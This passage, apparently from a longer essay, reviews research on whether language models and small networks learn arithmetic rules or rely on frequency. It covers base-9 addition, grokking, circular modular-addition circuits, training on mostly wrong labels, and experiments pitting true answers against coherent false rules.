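Researchers can also keep the mathematical truth fixed and change how common its notation is. In base 9, "13" means one nine and three ones, which is twelve, so "7 + 5 = 13" expresses the same truth as "7 + 5 = 12" in ordinary notation. To add in base 9, anyone who can add in base 10 only needs to carry at nine instead of ten.

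Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit additions in each of five bases. Its accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Base | Answer without a prompt to reason | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

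GPT-4 mostly interpreted the instructions correctly, since it could give the next number in base 9 in 90 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bases may not be equally hard. For instance, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. But sums in base 8 have even more digits, and GPT-4 did much better on them. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, and without solved examples GPT-4 did better in both than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This is good evidence that the frequency of a notation affected GPT-4's accuracy.

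The last column is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 had only memorised sums in base 10. Sixteen solved examples more than doubled its accuracy in base 9, and they cannot contain the answers to a thousand other problems, so GPT-4 probably already had most of a procedure that it was failing to use. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) reports similar evidence from a small language model trained on 1,000 additions in each of several bases. Earlier training on ordinary text seemed to help even in bases 3 and 19, although such text contains hardly any sums in those bases to memorise.

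A familiar notation can interfere with arithmetic in another. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints several responses to the sum 66 + 50 in base 7. One wrongly gives 116, the answer in base 10. Another converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83 and converts back to 146, which is correct.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The scores for GPT-J and GPT-4 are out of date. In a small experiment on number bases in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in every base. Smaller reasoning models still do worse in rare bases. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on problems in bases 7 and 10 with numbers of up to ten digits. Each model had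 32 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt succeeded on every base-10 addition, but on average 40 per cent of base-7 multiplications remained unsolved. Some of those failures may have come from the limit of 10,240 tokens per attempt, since attempts at base-7 multiplication used an average of 7,391.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8 per cent of three-digit additions in base 7 right at the first attempt, but it got 98 per cent of them right at least once in 32 attempts. Such a sum has several hundred possible answers, so random guessing would rarely have succeeded. The model could evidently do the calculation, but not reliably.

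In *AI-rithmetic*, Google researchers Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of random numbers and write just the answer. The two numbers always had the same length, from 1 to 100 digits. The models made more mistakes as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

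One kind was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted a few places. The other was the close carry, in which a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it fails to carry. An example would be answering 39 to 10 + 19, or 20 to 11 + 19. Close-carry errors looked roughly like independent accidents. If a model has probability p of going wrong at each borderline column, it gets a problem with n such columns right with probability

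(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and 15 borderline columns, the formula gives 86 per cent. It fitted some models closely and others only partly. Tokenisation also affected accuracy. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

This study does not test whether accuracy is independent of frequency. A random 20-digit number has almost certainly never appeared in any training text, so no such problem is more familiar than another, and differences in how often the numbers appeared cannot explain the errors on long numbers. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way of adding, but someone who knows how to add can also miss a carry or misalign two columns when working by hand. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a different explanation, that networks lose precision when they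 have to pick out the right token among many similar ones. Its formula for the error rate held in several tasks, including some where models still made errors after the researchers had given them the correct algorithm.

The effect of frequency is harder to measure in newer models because the leading companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the numbers in it as Razeghi and colleagues did with the Pile. Models can also do arithmetic by running code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate in the Google study when it could do this, and its remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) says that reliance on such tools increasingly overshadows research on what models can calculate without them. The evidence shows a clear frequency effect in models up to 2024 and much better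 performance on rare formulas and bases since then, but it does not show that the effect has disappeared.

### Frequency effects in people

Frequency also affects people's arithmetic. Adults answer 2 + 3 faster and more accurately than 9 + 7, a difference psychologists call the problem-size effect. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed young children on simple sums and found that they generally took longer as the smaller of the two numbers increased, which is what one would expect if they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults' times rose much more gradually, probably because they remember most of these answers and only occasionally have to work one out.

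In 1986, Mary Sue Hamann and Mark Ashcraft counted the sums in American primary-school textbooks and found that small sums appeared more often than large ones. Children therefore get the most practice on the sums that are easiest to count out, which makes it hard to separate the effect of practice from the effect of ease. The results from the Pile are hard to interpret for the same reason.

In 1991, Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp taught adults an unfamiliar arithmetic of letters, in which A + 2 = C. At first people counted through the alphabet, and they took longer when they had more letters to count. After many sessions with the same letters, this difference almost vanished because they had come to remember the answers. It returned when the researchers switched to new letters. The participants had known the rule all along, and practice had only made them faster on the problems they remembered.

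McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to frequency than language models, because people can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply one method to many versions of a task. They didn't give people the same tests, so this is a guess. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do badly at base 9 arithmetic under time pressure but could manage it with enough time. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what someone knows how to do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion.

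### Telling a missing rule from an unreliable one

A simple model shows why a frequency effect does not reveal by itself whether a system has the rule. Suppose that a system remembers the answer to a sum with probability r, which is higher for common sums, and otherwise calculates it and gets it right with probability c. If remembered answers are always correct, then

accuracy = r + (1 − r)c

The gap between common and rare sums is

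gap = (r for common sums − r for rare sums) × (1 − c)

Suppose r is 0.9 for common sums and 0.1 for rare ones. A system that cannot calculate (c = 0) then has a gap of 80 points, and one that calculates correctly 80 per cent of the time (c = 0.8) has a gap of 16 points. These invented examples happen to give gaps close to GPT-J's for multiplication and addition respectively, so GPT-J may have been able to add fairly well but barely multiply. The comparison is only suggestive, because calculation is also harder for some numbers than for others.

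The absence of a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers proves little either, since a complete lookup table would have no gap. Razeghi and colleagues similarly say that even a gap of zero would probably not demonstrate reasoning.

A better test uses sums for which r is zero, because accuracy on those is c. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* left about 500 pairs of two-digit numbers out of the training data, in both orders, and small models could still learn to solve the missing problems almost perfectly, having seen the individual numbers only in other problems. This is much stronger evidence of a rule than a small gap would be, at least for two-digit numbers.

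Accuracy also depended on where a problem appeared in the input. During training, every problem came after about 500 tokens of text. When a problem missing from the training data appeared alone at the start of the input, accuracy was low and erratic, even for a model that solved the same problems almost perfectly in their usual position. Testing only at the start of the input would have wrongly suggested that the model could not do the arithmetic.

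Giving a system extra attempts, solved examples and room for intermediate steps can also help to show whether it lacks the rule or has it but applies it unreliably. If it lacks the rule, this help should do little for sums it has never seen. If it applies the rule unreliably, accuracy on rare sums should rise towards accuracy on common ones, as it did when GPT-4 saw solved examples in base 9. Neither result would show what happens when common examples are wrong.

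## Networks trained on mostly wrong sums

Researchers can't easily control how many wrong sums a language model reads, so to study the effect of wrong examples they have mostly used small networks and added the errors themselves. The task is usually modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number P, as hours wrap round at 12. If P is 7, 5 + 4 is 2. There are only P × P pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can list every sum, replace any number of answers with random wrong ones (label noise), and test the network on pairs they left out of training. These experiments test generality, and whether a network can still learn a rule when most of its examples contradict it.

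### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of this kind, starting with tables that contained no errors. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. In one run, the network trained on half the entries in a table for division modulo 97. It got almost all of those right within 1,000 training steps but did no better than chance on the other half. Its accuracy on that other half began to rise only after about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to approach 100 per cent. The researchers called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

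Before the jump, the network behaved like a lookup table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a table and a rule can both fit every training example, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them.

Power and colleagues found that networks needed less than half as many examples to generalise with weight decay as with most of the other measures they tried. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. It is a form of regularisation, which covers any measure that discourages a network from memorising its training data.

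Networks can fail to grok a table even when all its entries are necessary truths. The researchers also tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and their networks never generalised within the training time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from. Every entry in that table is as necessary as 7 + 5 = 12, but the networks had no pattern they could pick up.

These networks learn a structure that several operations share, so they can fill in the table without treating the symbols as numbers. Relabeling the symbols turns the table for adding modulo 96 into the table for multiplying the numbers from 1 to 96 modulo 97. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular multiplication in effect converts it into addition.

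The generality is also limited because the table is finite. A network for P = 97 has one input for each number from 0 to 96, so it cannot take a larger number. It can apply a rule to pairs that were not in its training data, but only if both numbers appeared there in other pairs.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs for P = 113. The network had learned to place numbers round a circle, as on a clock with 113 hours, and to add them by adding their angles. It did this in four steps:

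1. It places a on a circle at the angle x = 2πka/P, where k is a whole number, and stores the position as two coordinates, cos x and sin x. It places b at y = 2πkb/P in the same way.
2. It finds the position of the sum using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

3. For each possible answer c, it turns back through the angle of c and computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P). This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
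4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the results, so the score for each answer c is proportional to

   Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The network outputs the answer with the highest score. The wrapping happens automatically because a full turn of the circle leads back to the starting point.

Suppose that P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. With k = 1, the number 5 is five-sevenths of the way round the circle and 4 is four-sevenths of the way round. Together they make nine-sevenths of a turn, which is one full turn and two-sevenths of another, the position of 2. In coordinates, 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum, which is the cosine for 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

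| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, not far behind the right one. The gap shrinks as P grows. When P is 113, the neighbours score 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. Other values of k place the same numbers in a different order round the circle, so wrong answers that score well for one value score badly for another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each corresponds to a wave that repeats every P/k numbers, giving periods from about 8.1 numbers down to 2.2.

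The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. When they removed any of the five periods from its scores, the loss rose sharply, but removing any other period did no harm. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. So the network does use these waves to get its answers, which a probe alone could not have established.

They also used the five periods to track the rule as it formed. The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular algorithm, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The researchers argue that the penalty favours the algorithm because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. A network can therefore contain much of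 a rule while its answers still look like pure memorisation.

Not every network learns this exact algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits. Most of these circuits still have periodic weights, and researchers have used this periodicity to look for the rule in networks trained on wrong answers.

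### Right answers to wrongly labelled sums

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. They varied the proportion of wrong answers, the amount of training data and the strength of regularisation, and sorted the networks into phases. In the table, "right" means an accuracy of at least 90 per cent.

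| Phase | Answers to unseen pairs | Answers to training pairs with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Right | Mostly the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | Right | Some wrong labels, some true answers |
| Full inversion | Right | True answers |
| Memorisation | Mostly wrong | Mostly the wrong labels |

"Inversion" means that these networks score higher on unseen pairs than on their training data. Other networks did badly on both.

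In one set of runs, the researchers trained on half of all pairs and corrupted 35 per cent of them, so about 1,650 of the 4,700 sums were wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong sums and still answered unseen pairs correctly (coexistence). With moderate weight decay, it repeated only some of the wrong sums. With stronger weight decay, it repeated almost none and scored about 65 per cent on the training data, because it gave the true answers where the labels were wrong. Even stronger weight decay shrank the weights towards zero, and the network lost the rule after learning it.

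Full inversion is strong evidence that a network does more than associate particular sums with particular answers. If the training data gave 5 + 4 as 61 on every pass and never as 9, the network would still answer 9, which it must have learned from other sums.

Doshi and colleagues traced the two kinds of answer to different neurons in the network's middle layer. Some neurons had strongly periodic weights, as the circular algorithm requires, and others did not. When they deleted neurons starting with the least periodic, the network stopped repeating the wrong labels but still answered unseen pairs correctly. When they started with the most periodic, the network could no longer answer unseen pairs correctly but still repeated the wrong labels.

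Regularisation changed the balance between these groups. Weight decay left few neurons without periodic weights. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence.

None of these methods detects whether an answer is false. Memorising an answer, right or wrong, takes weights that help with only one pair of numbers, while periodic weights help with thousands of pairs. Weight decay penalises both kinds of weights, but the periodic ones reduce the loss more. Weight decay removes the wrong answers because they do not fit the pattern that most helps with the rest of the data.

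### Recovering the rule at 80 per cent noise

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks of various widths on addition modulo 113, using half of all possible pairs. They replaced up to 80 per cent of the training answers with wrong ones, each chosen at random from the other 112 possibilities. At the highest noise levels, the networks memorised the wrong answers and did so badly on unseen pairs that, judged by their behaviour alone, they had failed to learn addition.

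The networks also started to memorise the wrong answers sooner than the right ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace this to a property of the addition table. Changing only one of the two numbers always changes the sum, so two correct examples with the same number in the same position, such as 5 + 4 and 5 + 6, never have the same answer. Randomly labelled examples with a number in common sometimes do, and then an adjustment that helps the network with one also helps with the other. In a complete table with 10 per cent noise, a wrongly labelled example matches on average about 2 others in this way, and a correct one about 0.2.

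The head start is brief and also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu and Lu trained another network to recognise handwritten digits, with 5 per cent of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, it reproduced 10.9 per cent of the wrong labels and 2.9 per cent of the right ones. After two passes, the figures were 6.5 and 46.3 per cent. The effect is weaker, or may disappear, when a network adjusts its weights after small batches of examples rather than after the whole training set.

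To find out whether the failing networks contained the rule, Liu and Lu filtered the networks' weights. Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights. The first sets how strongly the neuron responds to each value of a, the second does the same for b, and the third sets how much the neuron adds to the score of each answer c. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 waves with different periods. For each neuron, the researchers found the largest wave in the third list and kept only the wave with that period in each of the three lists. They then ran the filtered networks without further training.

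The filtered networks answered unseen pairs almost perfectly, even after training at 80 per cent noise. The discarded parts, run as a separate network, reproduced most of the wrong labels but did poorly on unseen pairs. This division makes sense because addition follows a regular pattern round the circle, which a few waves can represent. Random labels follow no such pattern, so a network needs an irregular mixture of many periods to store them.

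The filter kept only waves, but it did not line them up. In each neuron, the shift of the wave for c has to equal the sum of the shifts of the waves for a and b, which is how the network adds angles. If the shifts were unrelated, the neurons would not favour the right answer. Liu and Lu found that the shifts did match approximately, and the filter had not altered them. This counts against a possible objection that the researchers put the rule in themselves by keeping only waves when they knew that a network can add with them.

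Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, ran a similar test on smaller networks with P = 97. After training on 30 per cent of the pairs with 30 per cent noise, the networks got 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then replaced their weights with ideal waves, keeping only the periods and shifts from the trained networks, and accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. After applying the same procedure to random weights, Swaroop concluded that the procedure alone was not producing the high accuracy.

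The recovery was less complete in a transformer. Before filtering, it reproduced every wrong label and got 76.8 per cent of unseen pairs right. Liu and Lu then kept only the 20 strongest waves in its final layer, which raised its accuracy on unseen pairs to 87.8 per cent and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced to 36.8 per cent.

The objection about prior knowledge still partly holds, because the researchers had to know what kind of pattern to keep. When they selected whole neurons by the strength of their weights, which requires no such knowledge, accuracy improved much less. The rule was spread across many neurons that also stored wrong answers. The networks also could not apply the filter to themselves, so at 80 per cent noise their answers did not generalise even though their weights contained the rule.

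Something similar happens with facts that could have been otherwise, such as what people call a garment. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on data with shuffled labels, including pictures of clothing. The classifiers memorised the shuffled labels and did poorly on new pictures. Yet in nearly every case, a simple probe of at least one hidden layer identified new pictures much more accurately than the classifier did. Hidden information about the right answers is therefore not a sign that a network has recognised those answers as necessary.

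### Why the true rule wins

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat grokking as an early indication that networks can go beyond surface statistics. In what they call "principled understanding", a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The circular algorithm fits that description well, but this does not by itself show that a network that recovers addition from mostly wrong sums has found the truth in spite of the evidence.

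But the evidence still favours the truth. At 80 per cent noise, the correct rule fits 20 per cent of the training examples. The wrong answers are spread evenly over 112 alternatives, so a rule that is always wrong by the same amount, such as a + b + 1, fits only

80 per cent ÷ 112 ≈ 0.7 per cent

The true rule fits 28 times as many examples as any of these rival rules. A lookup table of the training labels would fit every example but give no answer for any pair outside the training data.

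A simple program could find the true rule by counting. For each training example, it would subtract a + b from the label, wrapping round at 113, and count how often each difference occurred. With half of all pairs, or about 6,384 examples, and 80 per cent noise, the difference would be 0 about 1,277 times, and each of the other 112 differences would occur about 46 times. If the program then applied the most common difference to every pair, it would get every unseen sum right, relying only on those counts.

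With more noise of the same kind, the correct rule would still fit more examples than any rule that is always off by the same amount, until the noise reached about 99.1 per cent. At 98 per cent, it would fit about 128 examples, compared with about 56 for each of the others. At about 99.1 per cent, every answer is equally likely, so the labels contain no information about the sums. Data can therefore be mostly wrong and still clearly identify the right rule, as long as the errors do not follow a consistent pattern.

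Wang and colleagues show that training depends on this majority in much the same way. For the early part of training, when the weights are small, they derive that

average push towards the rule = (1 − α) × push from fully correct data

where α is the proportion of noisy labels and the push is the change that each training step makes to the weights. Random labels also push on the weights, but in different directions that cancel out on average. At 80 per cent noise, the push towards the true rule is a fifth as strong as it would be with no noise. Weight decay pulls against it, and the waves grow only if the push is strong enough to win. The same weight decay that removes memorised errors at low noise could therefore prevent the rule from forming when correct examples are scarcer.

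The rule also gets worse as noise increases. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) built new predictors from what networks had learned about addition modulo 61 at two noise levels. Those based on 16 per cent noise were almost perfect, and those based on 32 per cent were worse. Liu and Lu also found that the shifts of the waves matched less closely at higher noise. Filtering can hide this decline, because the network is marked right as long as the correct answer gets the highest score.

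### How far this is independence from frequency

Every training pair appears equally often in these experiments, so they cannot show whether accuracy is the same for common and rare sums. They do test whether a network's answer to a sum depends on the answer the training data gave for it. In full inversion it does not, since the network gives the true answer to pairs that appeared only with a wrong one.

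A network can be independent of frequency in this sense and still depend on how often the rule as a whole holds in its training data. Mill could easily accept this result, since a person who has inferred a general law from experience may reject an observation that conflicts with it. That person would have had no reason to adopt the law if most observations had supported a different law.

A network's confidence in its answers also reflects how often the rule holds in its training data. Liu and Lu found that networks without enough capacity to memorise the noise often gave the true answer even to wrongly labelled pairs, but with lower confidence, in line with the proportion of correct labels. Training with cross-entropy loss encourages this match. Accuracy does not reveal the effect, because a network's most likely answer can still be right every time.

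A network that represented 5 + 4 = 9 as a necessary truth might represent the error rate in its training data separately from the sum, and mark every other answer as false, however probable that answer was as a label. The networks in these experiments output only the probabilities of the possible labels, so they cannot indicate whether an answer is true separately from how likely it is to appear.

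Random errors also don't follow a consistent rule that the network could learn instead of addition. If the wrong answers were all one too high, they would follow such a rule, and the circular algorithm could implement it with weights no larger than before by turning one step further round the circle.

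## Training on true and false answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a consistent rule. In the main experiments, small transformers learned from mathematics problems that each appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. This tested whether training favours true answers even when true and false answers are equally common.

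### Two kinds of wrong answer

A program generated 5,000 problems for each set of training data. The problems covered multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with every step written out. One problem was to expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the brackets to get 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

In the random condition, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip. For this problem it might end in 2x + 11, and the next problem would have an unrelated mistake. In the coherent condition, every problem of the same type breaks the same rule in the same way. For brackets, the false rule is

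a(b + c) = ab + c

It multiplies only the first term, so 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

Krestnikov expected the two conditions to differ because lowering cross-entropy is equivalent to encoding the text in fewer bits. One short rule covers all the correct answers to a type of problem, but random errors have no short description, so a network can reproduce them only by storing each one. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one. If this hypothesis is right, training should favour the truth over random errors but not over a coherent false rule.

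### Measuring a preference

The usual test compares a correct and a false answer to the same problem and records which one the network gives a higher probability. A network with no preference for truth can pass this test. Suppose that half the answers to "6 × 4 =" in the training data are 24 and the other half are spread evenly over 20, 22, 26 and 28. A network that reproduced those proportions would give 24 a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. The correct answer would win every comparison, although the network gave half its probability to false answers. If 22 and 24 swapped frequencies in the data, 22 would win every comparison.

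The revised version of the paper uses a share score, which counts all the false answers together:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible false answer)]

In the example, this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 0.5. A network that had memorised that this problem appeared with the answers 24 and 22, and gave each a probability of 0.5, would get the same score. Krestnikov measured the share on the training problems, where the proportions are known, so the frequency-matching baseline is exactly 50 per cent.

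### Results with equal numbers

When the false answers were random errors, the correct answer's share was 59.0 per cent in networks with 86 million parameters. Smaller networks trained on the same data showed no preference.

The loss is lowest when the network matches the proportions in the data, so a share of 59 per cent is higher than the loss alone would favour. This suggests that correct answers were easier to learn than errors. However, the score excludes any probability given to answers in neither group. A network that gave 0.50 to the correct answer, 0.35 to the possible false ones and 0.15 to malformed strings would also have a share of 59 per cent. It would predict correct answers better than errors, but it would not give correct answers more probability than their frequency in the data.

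No network of any size favoured true answers over those produced by a coherent false rule, with scores ranging from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent. An earlier version of the paper suggested that scores fell below 50 per cent because the false rules were simpler, but the revised version attributes the shortfall to the length of the answers. False rules that leave out part of the calculation tend to produce shorter answers, such as 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15. The networks wrote one character at a time, and an imperfect network loses a little probability at each character, which favours shorter answers. The shortfall therefore does not show that the networks favoured answers because they were false.

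In another set of runs, there were several possible false answers, and a network could learn to predict which one would be chosen. The correct answer's share fell to about 43 per cent, but it was still more probable than the chosen false answer. This is possible because the remaining share was split among all the false answers. For example, a network might give 0.43 to the correct answer, 0.35 to the chosen false answer and 0.22 to the other false answers. A pairwise test against the chosen false answer would then show a preference for truth, even though most of the probability went to false answers.

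This result only partly fits the hypothesis. It supports the idea that errors compete better with the truth when they follow a pattern. But several false answers and a method for choosing between them should take longer to describe than one true rule, so the hypothesis does not obviously explain why the correct answer fell below half.

### The single-rule exception and the withdrawn claims

Krestnikov withdrew some claims made in earlier versions of the paper. One earlier abstract reported that the preference for truth over random errors grew from 65 per cent in the smallest networks to 85 per cent in the largest. It also reported that a single false rule removed the preference and that two competing false rules were enough to restore it. All these figures came from the pairwise test.

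The experiment with competing rules shows how much the choice of test matters. Half the training solutions were correct, and each of the others followed a false rule picked at random from several. The table compares the results for 3.5-million-parameter networks with the probabilities that pure frequency matching would produce.

| False rules | Correct answer, if matched | Each false answer, if matched | Pairs won by the correct answer |
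|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 82.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 84.8% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 88.3% |

The correct answer won most pairs in every case except that of the single false rule. The original explanation was that a network facing two or more rules also has to record which one applies to each problem, which takes one bit per problem for two rules and about 3.3 bits for ten. But a network that only matched frequencies would also produce a difference. Neither answer should win consistently with one false rule, because the two are equally probable. With two false rules, the correct answer is twice as probable as either rival and should win every time. The rise from 46.6 per cent with one rule to 77.6 per cent with two is therefore not evidence that the networks preferred the truth. Frequency matching does not inflate the single-rule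 result, which shows no preference for the truth.

The same problem affects a finding that seemed to show great resistance to error. When only 10 per cent of solutions were correct and the rest contained random errors, the correct answer still won 67 per cent of pairs. Frequency matching could also produce this result, because the correct answer would be more common than any single wrong answer if the errors on a problem were spread evenly over more than nine possible answers.

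The networks also had to write out solutions to 500 problems. Those with 86 million parameters got 52.8 per cent right after training with random errors and 35.6 per cent after training with coherent ones. At each step the network wrote the character it rated most probable, so this test also favours the correct answer when the false ones are spread out. Networks of this size trained with random errors got 79.5 per cent of derivatives right but none of the multi-step arithmetic, so their overall scores measure skill at rearranging algebra more than skill at adding numbers.

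### Unequal numbers

Another set of training data paired each correct answer with four random errors, so 80 per cent of the answers were false, the same proportion as in the noisiest modular addition experiments of Liu and Lu. Frequency matching would give the correct answer 20 per cent of the probability, but the network gave it 36.1 per cent. Although this is well below half, the correct answer could easily have been the most probable single answer, so the network might have appeared to overcome the noise completely in a test that scored only its first choice.

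When false answers followed a coherent rule and outnumbered true ones, networks usually preferred the false answers. Krestnikov tested this in networks with 3.5 million parameters that saw each problem only once, solved either correctly or by the false rule. When the false rule accounted for 60 per cent of the solutions, the networks preferred its answer in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent, they preferred it in 90 per cent. A network that matched the training frequencies perfectly would prefer the more common answer in every pair, so these figures do not mean that the networks overestimated how common the false rule was. They preferred its answer less often than a perfect matcher would, presumably because their estimates varied from one problem to the next.

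The networks treated false rules of algebra, which could not have been true, much like false statements about facts that could have been otherwise. Krestnikov ran a similar comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, whose facts are mostly contingent. One version replaced each name in the altered paragraphs with a random name of the same kind. The other replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Against the consistent version, the networks favoured the original paragraph in between 45.9 and 48.7 per cent of pairs, depending on their size, which is close to the results for coherent mathematical errors. A network with a necessity representation might have favoured the true version more often in algebra than in the Wikipedia paragraphs.

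### How far the results extend to larger models

The 59.0 per cent share comes from networks far smaller than current language models. The largest network in the project had 3.08 billion parameters and learned only from synthetic mathematics. Another, with 490 million parameters, learned from web text with contradictory problems mixed in. Krestnikov could not list every possible false answer for that test, so the revised paper reports only pairwise accuracy for it and treats the result as descriptive.

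The effect of network size is also hard to separate from how far each network had progressed in training. Networks of the four main sizes, up to 86 million parameters, all trained for 5,000 steps, and a small network might have needed more steps to develop the preference that the largest one showed. Researchers would need to train them all for longer to find out.

Ordinary text also differs from these data in having many connections between subjects. A false rule for brackets would conflict with shopping bills, measurements and other parts of algebra. Krestnikov imitated this by adding a check to each solution, such as substituting a number for x or undoing each step of a calculation. After a correct solution, the check always comes out right. After a false one, it leaves a discrepancy that changes from problem to problem. With the false bracket rule the discrepancy would be

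a(b + c) − (ab + c) = (a − 1)c

which is 10 for 3 × (2x + 5) and 21 for 4 × (x + 7).

In the smallest networks, the correct solution won 70.9 per cent of pairs with the checks, compared with 44.3 per cent on the same tasks without them. This can happen without a network noticing a contradiction, because discrepancies only have to be harder for it to predict than checks that come out right. The formula above is a short rule, and a network that learned it could predict the failed checks as well as the successful ones. The correct solution's share of wins fell to 60.6 per cent in networks with 86 million parameters, as it would if larger networks were better at learning such patterns, but that figure comes from only two training runs.

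The checks resemble Quine's web of belief, in which giving up a piece of arithmetic forces changes elsewhere. A false rule that stands alone is no harder for a network to learn than a true one. But if the rule has to fit the rest of the data, the network must also learn either many exceptions or matching changes to other rules. How strongly this favours the truth in real training text is unknown.

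### Wrong about multiplication, or right about something else

Ignoring the brackets in 3 × (2x + 5) gives 3 × 2x + 5, which equals 6x + 5. The false rule is therefore correct for a notation in which brackets have no effect. A network that has learned this rule may have learned multiplication incorrectly, or it may have learned a different function written with the same signs.

Quine made a similar point about logic, writing that someone who tries to deny a basic logical law "only changes the subject", because they no longer mean the same thing by words such as "not" and "or". *Denying the Doctrine and Changing the Subject* argues that this is wrong and depends on a mistaken view of what it is to understand someone. If Quine was right, and the point carries over to arithmetic, nobody could be wrong about a basic rule of multiplication, since breaking the rule would show that they meant something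 else. But a teacher can usually say that a child who multiplies only the first term in the brackets has made a mistake, because the child is trying to multiply, multiplies correctly elsewhere and accepts the correction.

Those grounds are mostly missing for Krestnikov's networks. Nobody corrected them, and their training data gave both answers to the same problem equally often. The two rules give different answers to those problems, whereas Kripke's invented function "quus" matches addition on every sum a person has met so far. A network that gives each answer a probability of about a half has learned that people continue the string in two ways, but it doesn't treat either answer as the product.

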